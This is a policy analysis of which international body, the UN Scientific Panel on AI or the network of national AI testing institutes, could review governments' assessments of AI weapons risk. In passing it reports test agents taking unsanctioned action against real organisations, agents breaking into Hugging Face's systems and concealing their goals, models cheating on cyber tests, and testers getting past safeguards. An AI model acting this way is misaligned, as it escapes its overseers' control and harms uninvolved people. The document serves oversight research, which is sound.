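# Which international body could host expert review of national AI weapons-risk assessments

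## What a host for the review would have to do

A national AI weapons-risk assessment is a government's written judgement of how far the AI models available in its territory could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. It also covers how well the safeguards on those models work. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can now also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. No treaty requires states to write such assessments or to let outsiders read them, and there is no public record of an international body reviewing one.

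If states agreed to have their assessments reviewed, some institution, here called the host, would have to receive the files, find the experts, protect secret information and deliver the conclusions. Which institution would suit depends on what this work involves, which in turn depends on what governments already write.

### What governments write today

The nearest thing to a public national assessment is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested AI models since November 2023. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems. It covers cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the strength of companies' safeguards, and subjects that have little to do with weapons, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But they pooled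 the results to show trends, did not set out to compare particular models or companies, and withheld the details of their high-risk tests. Before the report, AISI had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The American counterpart assesses one model at a time. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page file by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese company's open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published the model itself and anyone can run a copy. The file describes its scope, its sources (the centre's own tests and the developer's claims), the model's abilities and safeguards and, in an appendix, the testers' setup. On cyber skills, the model was about level with a leading American model released four months earlier. It refused most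 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that called for building a working attack on a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The biology test scored how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

Neither document is a full national assessment. AISI's is broad enough but names no models, while CAISI's covers a single model and does not assess what its release means for the safety of the United States. Neither covers nuclear or radiological weapons. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation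 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests, focusing on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. If the United States has a nuclear chapter, it is probably secret.

Other governments are building up similar offices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members, including Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some governments work in pairs. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber skills of another Chinese model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

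Publication is less dependable than this list suggests. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by early November 2026. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. An outside reviewer who relied on public documents would therefore have little evidence to assess.

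### How testers measure uplift

The central claim in any such assessment is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful task with an AI model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. The most direct test is to randomly assign people of similar background to two groups, one with the internet alone and one with an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in or a written plan that nobody carries out, and graders compare the results.

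AISI made this kind of comparison for laboratory work. It found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology procedure, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on the success rate depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 2 per cent did, 4.7 times the odds means about 9 per cent in the AI group. If 20 per cent did, it means about 54 per cent. A minister would read those two results very differently. The experiment also tested only whether people could write the instructions, not whether they could follow them in a laboratory.

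Trials with people are slow and expensive, so testers rely on cheaper substitutes such as question sets, simulated computer networks, and requests that a well-guarded model ought to refuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent chemistry test that the company Scale AI produced with the American centre to help agencies judge the risk a model poses. Because such tests measure only the model, testers have to infer what a person would gain from it.

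The methods for these assessments are still unsettled. The first public draft of American guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Small choices in how a test is run change the results. CAISI notes that it tends to score models lower than other testers do on one common programming test, probably because of differences in set-up. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power during a test changes how capable a model appears. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a safe test cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a real crisis, so testers should state the limits of their results. Two honest governments could therefore test the same model and disagree, which is a large part of the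 case for outside review.

### Synthesis, review and verification

"International assessment of AI risk" can mean any of three jobs, and a body that does one well may be unable to do the others.

Synthesis means summarising existing research for all governments without assessing any one of them. The best-known example in this field is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) pointed out that the report's writers relied on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. It also argued that such an assessment should avoid prescribing policy, to keep its credibility and stay out of global politics. Both features suit a summary of the literature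 but not the examination of a government's secret file.

In an expert review, outside specialists read one state's assessment, ask questions about it and report on its quality. The UN system already does something close to this. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, describes an arrangement in which governments assess their own risks within a UN framework, and UN staff then collate the reports and may send follow-up questions. The World Health Organization works this way on epidemics. Fournier-Tombs suggests that national AI institutes could one day report to the UN's scientific panel on AI in the same way. That arrangement is meant to build a global picture from national reports, though she warns that their quality may vary a great deal between countries. An expert review would examine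 those differences in quality.

In verification, inspectors check whether a state keeps a promise. The promise must be precise enough for them to tell when it has been broken, and they need evidence beyond what the state chooses to show them. States have made no such promise about AI models and weapons, so for now there is nothing to verify.

Suppose an invented country, State A, has assessed whether AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Scientists writing a synthesis would ask what research shows about how much AI models help such people. Reviewers would ask whether the evidence in State A's file supports its government's conclusion that the models available there give them little help. Inspectors would ask whether State A has kept a promise to block models above some agreed level of danger. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.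 A careful, honest assessment may conclude that the danger is high, and a government may write a poor assessment even if it keeps every promise.

### State A's file, from arrival to report

Suppose State A sends the host a 200-page assessment. Every participating state can read the first 160 pages, but the last 40 are a secret annex containing the test questions, the models' answers and the weaknesses testers found in two companies' safeguards. The government concludes that AI models available in State A give an untrained person little extra help with a biological weapon but considerable extra help with a cyberattack.

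The host's staff first check that the file is complete. They need a legal text that entitles the host to accept it and an agreed template to check it against. They notice that State A has left out nuclear weapons. It has also left out foreign open-weight models, which anyone in the country can download. Without a template, the staff cannot call either omission a gap. The Network's first guidance on good practice, finished in July 2026, would supply part of the template. It covers how to define a test's purpose, how to make results comparable and what records to keep. But it is general advice for testers, so states would still have to agree on what a weapons file must contain.

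Then the host picks reviewers, perhaps eight of them, with knowledge of virology, chemistry, nuclear engineering, network security, statistics and AI model testing. Many of the people who know AI testing best work for AI companies or for the government institutes that write these assessments. State A objects to two names, one from a rival country and one who advises a competitor of its largest AI company. So the host needs a roster, rules on conflicts of interest and a limit on objections. If any participating state can reject any reviewer, governments will be able to exclude experts who have criticized them.

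The reviewers now have to read the annex, so the host needs a confidentiality regime, meaning binding rules, clearances and penalties for the handling of secret information. According to AISI's account of the Network's work, even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argues for as much openness as possible in testing, would withhold weapons-related and cyber test material, because publication could help attackers and spoil the tests for later use. The evidence for State A's conclusions is in that material, so reviewers who saw only the open pages could do little to check those conclusions.

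After reading, the reviewers send questions. They might ask what share of the internet-only group succeeded in the biology trial, or whether the safeguards were on or off. CAISI switched off some safeguards on American models when it measured their abilities and left them on when it measured refusals. A tester who left them on while measuring abilities would understate what a model can do. The reviewers might also ask whether anybody checked for cheating, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. The host therefore needs people who know where tests go wrong, a right to ask questions and a deadline for answers.

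Some reviewers will want to go further and rerun a test, which is a much bigger task. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it then changed its security arrangements. If an institute with nearly three years of practice can lose control of a test, a host without its own laboratories should probably only ask questions.

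Next, the reviewers write in their draft that State A's testers gave the models too little computing power, and that the evidence therefore does not support the words "little uplift" for biology. This is a state-specific finding, meaning a conclusion about the assessment or conduct of a named state. The host may make such a finding only if its founding text allows it.

State A then replies. It corrects a wrong date and rejects the finding about computing power. State B, where the developers of several tested models are based, also complains, although it was not under review. Complaints like State B's would be common, since a government has to assess whatever models its residents can get. For example, a review of CAISI's file on GLM-5.2 would concern a Chinese company as well as the American government. The host needs a procedure that lets states correct factual errors and publish their disagreement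 without giving them a veto.

Finally, the host would have to report its findings to State A alone, to all participating states or to the public. Somebody has to approve the report, and the approval rule also determines how long it takes. According to Pouget and colleagues, representatives of 195 governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Under that rule, State A would help approve the finding about itself. The finding would also arrive far too late, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and, according to NIST, its successor less than two months later, on 14 August.

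### Five tests for a host

What the host needed at each of these stages falls under five headings, and any candidate can be examined against them.

| Test | What to ask of a candidate | Where State A's file depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Does the text that says what the body may do, and for whom, let it receive a state's file, ask questions and make a state-specific finding? | Arrival, questions, draft |
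| Membership and decision rule | Which states belong, and can one of them stop a reviewer's appointment or a report? | Choice of reviewers, reply, report |
| Technical competence | Can it find people who understand AI testing as well as each kind of weapon? | Choice of reviewers, questions |
| Secure handling | Does it have a confidentiality regime that State A would trust with the annex? | Reading |
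| Money and staff | Can it pay for reviewers and a secretariat, the permanent staff who run the work between meetings? | Every stage |

Money is probably the easiest of the five. If eight reviewers each spend 15 working days on a file and the host handles ten files a year, the reviewing takes 1,200 days, or five to six full-time specialists. Cleared staff, secure rooms and translation would add to the cost, perhaps several times over. For comparison, the American centre has $10 million a year and its British counterpart about eight times as much, according to ABC News. A host could hire people with some of the competence it lacks, but only its member states can give it a mandate or change its voting rule.

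The choice of host matters because governments have already fixed most of the answers in the table for any existing body, and they did so for other purposes. Suppose State A's file goes to a body with a consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any participating state objects. State A can then block the finding on biology, however good the reviewers are. If the body has never held secrets, State A would probably withhold the annex, and the reviewers would never learn how much computing power the testers used. A small group of friendly governments might avoid both problems but still receive no file from the countries whose models worry its members most.

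Member states could rewrite a body's rules before giving it the work, but the governments that would have to agree include those with the most to fear from a review, and a larger membership is likely to include more of them. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the wide membership that brings political acceptance also reduces speed and clarity. They were writing about synthesis, which doesn't require governments to hand over secrets or read a judgement of their own work. A review would require both, so the conflict should be sharper. Founding a new body would avoid inherited rules, but governments would have to negotiate every rule from scratch.

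## The case for the UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations already has a standing group of scientists that assesses AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). It has 40 members and first met in March 2026. Its founders created it to inform governments about AI in general, so the argument for sending it State A's file rests on qualities they gave it for a different purpose.

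### What the Panel would bring to a review

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has political standing that is hard to match. According to its *FAQ*, the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. A government asked for its risk assessment would be dealing with a body it had helped to set up.

The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over an objection from the United States. They serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. According to the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July, each member has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to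 take instructions from any government.

Governments cannot edit what the Panel writes. The UN says the findings need no UN review or approval, and the founding resolution does not provide for states to vote on the text. If the Panel found that State A's testers had given the models too little computing power, State A could dispute the finding but not remove it.

Negotiators disagreed about that independence. Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a light guiding role and more say over nominations. The richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. All sides agreed more readily that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

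The Panel also works quickly, and produced the July report about three months after its first meeting. In September it published a shorter thematic brief on a single event that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and raises the graver worry that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The brief is the closest the Panel has come to examining a particular case, and the Panel was willing to be critical, but the subjects were companies, which have no vote in the General Assembly.

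### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Panel's powers come from UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs whenever its members think them necessary.

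A published national assessment arguably counts as existing research. If so, the panel's members could already compare the methods in AISI's trends report and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and publish a brief on how well the evidence supports the conclusions. The resolution also lets them consult outside experts informally, so they could put questions to the testers, who would be free not to answer.

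The resolution does not entitle the Panel to receive unpublished files, question governments or set deadlines for their replies. The Panel also has no rules for handling secret information. It could therefore analyse whatever State A chose to publish, but not the secret annex.

Reviewers can remain "non-prescriptive" while writing that the evidence does not support the words "little uplift", because this does not tell State A to do anything. Advising the government to rerun the test or withdraw a model would probably be prescriptive. The limit matters more for the template against which a host would check each file. The FAQ rules out setting rules or enforcing standards, so the Panel could report which test methods produce reliable results but could not require any government to use them.

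The resolution also confines the Panel to the "non-military domain", which limits the chapters of State A's file that its members could discuss. The phrase appears in the preamble, and the Assembly did not define it. A private person who uses a chatbot to grow a pathogen has no military purpose, so the mandate seems to cover that kind of misuse. The members took this view in their July report, where they listed malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the subjects on which they need better evidence. In the same report they placed such misuse outside their mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The Panel could therefore examine whether AI helps a lone extremist make a nerve agent, but it could not examine a state's own weapons work.

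Governments' weapons-risk assessments now mostly cover misuse by private actors, which would fall within the panel's non-military mandate. The hard cases involve people who are neither private citizens nor soldiers. An intelligence service that uses AI to break into a foreign power grid may be a civilian agency, and a criminal gang may work for a government one month and for itself the next. An insurgent army is a non-state actor with a military purpose.

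The evidence may also come from the military. Suppose State A's defence laboratory tested what untrained civilians could do with a model. The resolution's wording refers to the purpose of the AI, not to who ran the test, so the results should count as non-military. A government that wanted to withhold them could argue the opposite, and the resolution provides no procedure for settling the dispute. So far the members have interpreted the limit themselves, which works as long as no state has much to lose from their interpretation.

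### What the July report contains on misuse

The preliminary report covers health, farming, jobs, elections and child safety, and devotes little space to weapons. Cyberattacks get the fullest treatment. A case study describes how Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The members also cite CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known flaw in real software. The best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. The members point out that the same skill helps defenders who want to repair the flaws.

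The panel wrote a few sentences on biology, concluding that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. It gave no figure for uplift, although AISI had already published one for virology. It listed chemical misuse in the same evidence-gap entry as biology and did not discuss it separately.

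This is a fair allocation of space in a survey for every government, but it means the Panel's published work offers little evidence of the skill a review would need most. Someone checking State A's biology chapter has to judge the quality of an uplift trial, and the Panel's members did not have to do that to write their passage on biology.

They did make a strong argument for having reviews at all. Government experts, they wrote, mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves. If so, most governments that received State A's assessment could not check it.

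### Members, staff and money

The Assembly asked for members with expertise in AI and related fields. The Panel describes their backgrounds as covering technical AI, its applications and safety, and policy and ethics, but does not list weapons science. The members could set up a working group and invite a virologist or a nuclear engineer to advise it, but informal advice is a weak basis for a finding that a government will contest.

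The Panel's 40 members also lack the time to do the reviews themselves. Ten files a year would take the 1,200 working days estimated earlier, or 30 days per member, on top of the annual report and their ordinary jobs. The Panel would need a separate roster of paid reviewers and would mainly supervise them.

The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". The July report names 21 people in the secretariat, from seven parts of the UN system, but only three are there to edit and draft. Those three answer to the Panel on substance and to the UN University, their employer, on administration. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the whole group, although Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. Existing resources were not enough. The secretariat says the Panel could not have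 done its work without contributions from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Nominees to the Panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one member at Google DeepMind and one at a Microsoft laboratory.

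Within days of the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had named its donors but published no amounts, conditions or declarations by individual members. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so the criticism did not come from people who wanted it to fail. They also objected that the members warn against relying on developers' tests of their own models but rely heavily on such evidence themselves. The cyber case study supports this objection, since much of it rests on Anthropic's account of its own model.

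On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, the British outlet Byline Times ran a longer investigation. Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. At least one link of this kind was already public. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group whose name the Panel's private donor carries, announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

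A conflict of interest is a reason to look for influence, not proof of it. An undeclared interest does limited damage in a survey of published research, because outsiders can check the sources. With a review of a secret annex, they would have to take the reviewers' word for what the annex contained. State A's largest AI company would also want to know whether a reviewer, or the reviewer's funder, owned shares in a competitor. States already raise such doubts. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

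Other scientific bodies have workable conflict-of-interest rules that the panel could copy. Tucker and colleagues describe a range, from the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which keeps them confidential and has a standing committee examine them. Tucker and colleagues favour full publication and rules on when a member must step aside. Confidential declarations may suit weapons reviews better, because a public list of the people who have read several countries' secret annexes would help spies.

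### Designs from before the Panel existed

Some of the Panel's early advocates had already proposed answers to several of these problems. Four months before the Assembly acted, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a design from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative with separate political and scientific layers. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report. Below it, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report with help from four working groups, including one on AI's capabilities and risks.

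Under the proposed voting rule, the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. With all 40 states voting, State A would need 27 votes to remove a sentence. This avoids the single-state veto that a consensus rule creates. But the council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the final report, so 14 states could block it. The rule was meant for annual surveys, and a government might not find it hard to gather 14 votes against a review of its own file.

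The proposal would have barred from the expert committee anyone currently working for a government or a company, as well as consultants who earned significant sums from either. Each working group could have had up to three members with industry ties. The risk group would have had a co-chair from the network of national AI testing institutes, with the British institute as the intended choice. The group would draw on the institutes' work and could propose a common definition of risk and thresholds for judging it. This would connect the Panel with people who know how tests go wrong, but it would be awkward for reviews because the same people write the assessments.

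The Assembly adopted almost none of this. It created one body of 40 individuals, left working groups to the members' discretion and set no voting rule. Oweke notes that the resolution does not explain how the Panel should settle its procedures, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have had to work them out. The July report reflects "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Nobody has published the threshold at which a disagreement becomes a dissent, or said whether members should step aside when the subject is their own country. Such rules aren't essential for a survey, but State A's lawyers would ask for them immediately.

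The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, published two earlier papers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote the first, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with Suleyman, Cuéllar and others. Industry leaders were therefore among the idea's first sponsors, which may help explain why governments were so keen to keep companies at a distance two years later. In the second paper (2024), Pouget and colleagues doubted that one institution could do the job alone. There are now two international syntheses.

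### The International AI Safety Report

The other synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023. AISI helped produce the first full edition, published in January 2025 ahead of a summit in Paris, and Morse and colleagues say this gave the institute valuable experience. The report overlaps a good deal with the UN Panel's work. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, is also the lead author of the 2026 edition, and the Panel's July report cites that edition repeatedly, including on the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long for evidence.

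The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject than the Panel, and its writers have worked alongside AISI, a British government institute that tests models, so it has easier access to technical knowledge. Its serious defect as a host is that, if AISI ran the secretariat for reviews, Britain would be organising the review of its own assessment as well as State A's. The report also lacks the General Assembly mandate that is the best reason for considering the Panel.

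### What would have to change, and who decides

The panel's members could, on their own authority, publish their working methods, write rules for handling disagreement, form a working group on weapons misuse and issue a brief on the assessments that governments have already published. In the July report, they offered to take on new tasks that member states set.

A real review would need a new General Assembly resolution allowing the Panel to receive unpublished national assessments, question governments and make findings about a named state. Making such findings would change how governments see the Panel's scientists. The Assembly would also have to decide how the non-military limit applies to borderline cases, since State A would otherwise decide for itself. The work would need a budget beyond "existing resources", and voluntary contributions would be a poor substitute. If Germany or Japan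 paid for the reviews, other governments would have reason to doubt the Panel's impartiality when it reviewed that country's assessment. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding for the Panel's present work for much the same reason.

The Panel's mandate is easier to change than that of a body that works by consensus, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly and the most important questions take a two-thirds majority. But a vote there would not oblige governments to send anything, so a majority could create a review that the governments with the most advanced AI ignore.

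In the last paragraph of resolution 79/325, the General Assembly provided that it may decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference" when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Compact is the 2024 agreement on digital technology in which states first committed to creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Before the review, the Panel's next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments on priorities for AI governance and feed the results into the review. A government that wants the Panel to examine weapons-risk files should therefore have its draft ready by spring 2027.

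The Assembly could amend the resolution at any time, but the 2027 review is the only occasion when states have already agreed to reopen it. They could also use the review to narrow the Panel's work or let the Panel lapse. Supporters who fear this may prefer not to add the most contentious possible task to the same negotiation.

A more modest arrangement would need no amendment. In her Global Observatory article, Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with global risks and look at individual countries only later, and she suggested that a separate observatory could do the country-level analysis and share its results. If this model were applied to weapons risk, another host would receive State A's file, question its testers and publish whatever could safely be made public. The published part would then be existing research, which the Panel could compare with the reviews of other countries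 under its current mandate.

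## The case for the network of national AI testing institutes

A host that receives State A's file and questions its testers needs people who have run such tests. Governments already employ many of them in the Network's testing institutes, which is the best argument for holding reviews there. In April 2026 Britain's AISI showed that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and many other countries wanted to learn from its work, the British technology secretary said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

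Some members can also call on weapons specialists. In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the Network's launch, the taskforce was to test AI models in nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber security, among other fields. An institute with such a taskforce could borrow a nuclear engineer or a virologist from another department, if that department agreed, while the UN Panel would have to find these specialists from outside.

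The members have also practised working together. Since 2024 they have run three joint exercises, in which institutes from several countries tested the same AI models and compared results.

### Ten members and a change of name

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the signatories set no specific goals or mechanisms and listed only what cooperation "may include", such as sharing resources and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the European Union.

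The institutes first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The ten members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose four areas of work: safety research, good testing practice, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at every stage of development.

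The Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), issued at that first meeting, is the closest its members came to a mandate for reviews. The members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. A reviewer could apply some of these criteria. "Actionable" suggests that a government should decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate, so that a result can lead to a decision. "Reproducible" means keeping records good enough for independent evaluators to repeat and check the work. The members added that their cooperation "may involve conducting joint risk assessments".

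In the same paragraph they kept their "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" assessments in line with their own frameworks. If the Network's reviewers complained that State A had left nuclear weapons out of its file, State A could cite that sentence.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

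### What the Network is in law

The Network appears to have no legal personality, which it would need to hire staff, sign contracts and make agreements in its own name. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it, when it began, as more a gathering of different entities than an entity itself. At that time it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, no secretariat and no dedicated funding. The British and American governments organised its meetings and paid for the work.

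The members planned to discuss governance in San Francisco. Their main announcements since then, in December 2025 and in February and July 2026, do not mention a charter, staff, a budget or a voting rule. Britain holds the new post of coordinator, which gives the Network no powers.

State A therefore could not send its file to the Network itself. It would have to send the file to AISI or another national institute, which would hold it under its own country's secrecy and freedom of information laws. The Network has no procedure for adopting a finding about State A and no office to receive State A's reply.

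### Three joint tests

The network's first exercise was its simplest, and it is the most useful evidence of how reviews might go. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and skill in 14 languages, and met every week to compare their work.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores that Singapore, Britain and the United States each recorded for the same model. On the mathematics test, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The three teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected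 score was 96.2. On the reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3 and the United States at 82.7. Neither had made an error, but the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

A nine-point gap would matter in a weapons-risk assessment, because testers who put little effort into prompting will understate what a model can do. In the exercise, one government's testers also found a fault in another's work and got it corrected. But the stakes were low, because no government had based a security judgement on how well Llama solves school mathematics problems.

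Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, published in February 2025, which tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one of which measured whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information, in nine languages. Human graders passed the larger of two agents on about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller on about 23 per cent. Two other AI models graded the same work. They disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

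The other part is the closest the Network has come to weapons-related testing. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. One set of 79 puzzles had faults of the kind a reviewer would look for, which make a model look less dangerous than it is. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computer in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's.

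The testers also doubled the amount of text an agent could process before they stopped it, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), but the models solved almost no more puzzles. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models might solve more with a higher limit, and suggest plotting success against several limits before the main test. If State A's testers had made such a plot for their biology tests, the reviewers could use it to settle the argument over computing power.

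However, the participants in these exercises wanted to learn how to test, and they treated the models' scores as secondary. They published nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ran no trial comparing people with and without an AI model.

### Agreed practice in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Under these points, testers should state what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check their own results for errors, report each test separately, give the uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists, all of which would help a reviewer.

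Their five open questions matter more for weapons-risk assessments. The members had not settled whether testers should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being measured could lead to harm. A weapons-risk assessment can hardly do without one, because a model's high score in virology means little without an explanation of how a person would use its help. Participants also did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, and the host would need such a template.

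The Network published its first full guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer marks, often with another AI model as the grader. Reviewers could turn some of its advice directly into questions. Testers should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report their score from a separate set. They should record which settings they tried and discarded, keep full transcripts, and state whether safeguards were on or off. But the Network's members left out most of what a weapons-risk assessment would contain.

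| Part of State A's file | What the Network has done |
|---|---|
| Automatically marked questions on biology and chemistry | The 2026 guidance applies, but sets no weapons-related questions or danger levels |
| Trials of uplift with people | Outside the guidance, which refers readers to advice from the research organisation RAND |
| Attempts to break safeguards | Outside the guidance |
| Hacking by AI agents | Joint test in 2025; outside the guidance, but agents are a priority for the next round |
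| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No published joint work |
| The conclusion, such as "little uplift" | Outside the guidance, which does not cover interpreting results |

Interpreting test results was one of the Network's four areas of work in 2024. The members may return to it, since they say later publications may cover the subjects they left out. So far they have agreed on much about how to run a test but very little about what a government may conclude from the results, which the reviewers of State A's file would have to judge.

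### Reviewers who are also authors

The obvious objection to the Network is that its members would be reviewing their own work. In the simplest case, State A's institute writes an assessment and then helps review it. A rule excluding members from their own cases would prevent that and leave nine members to do the review.

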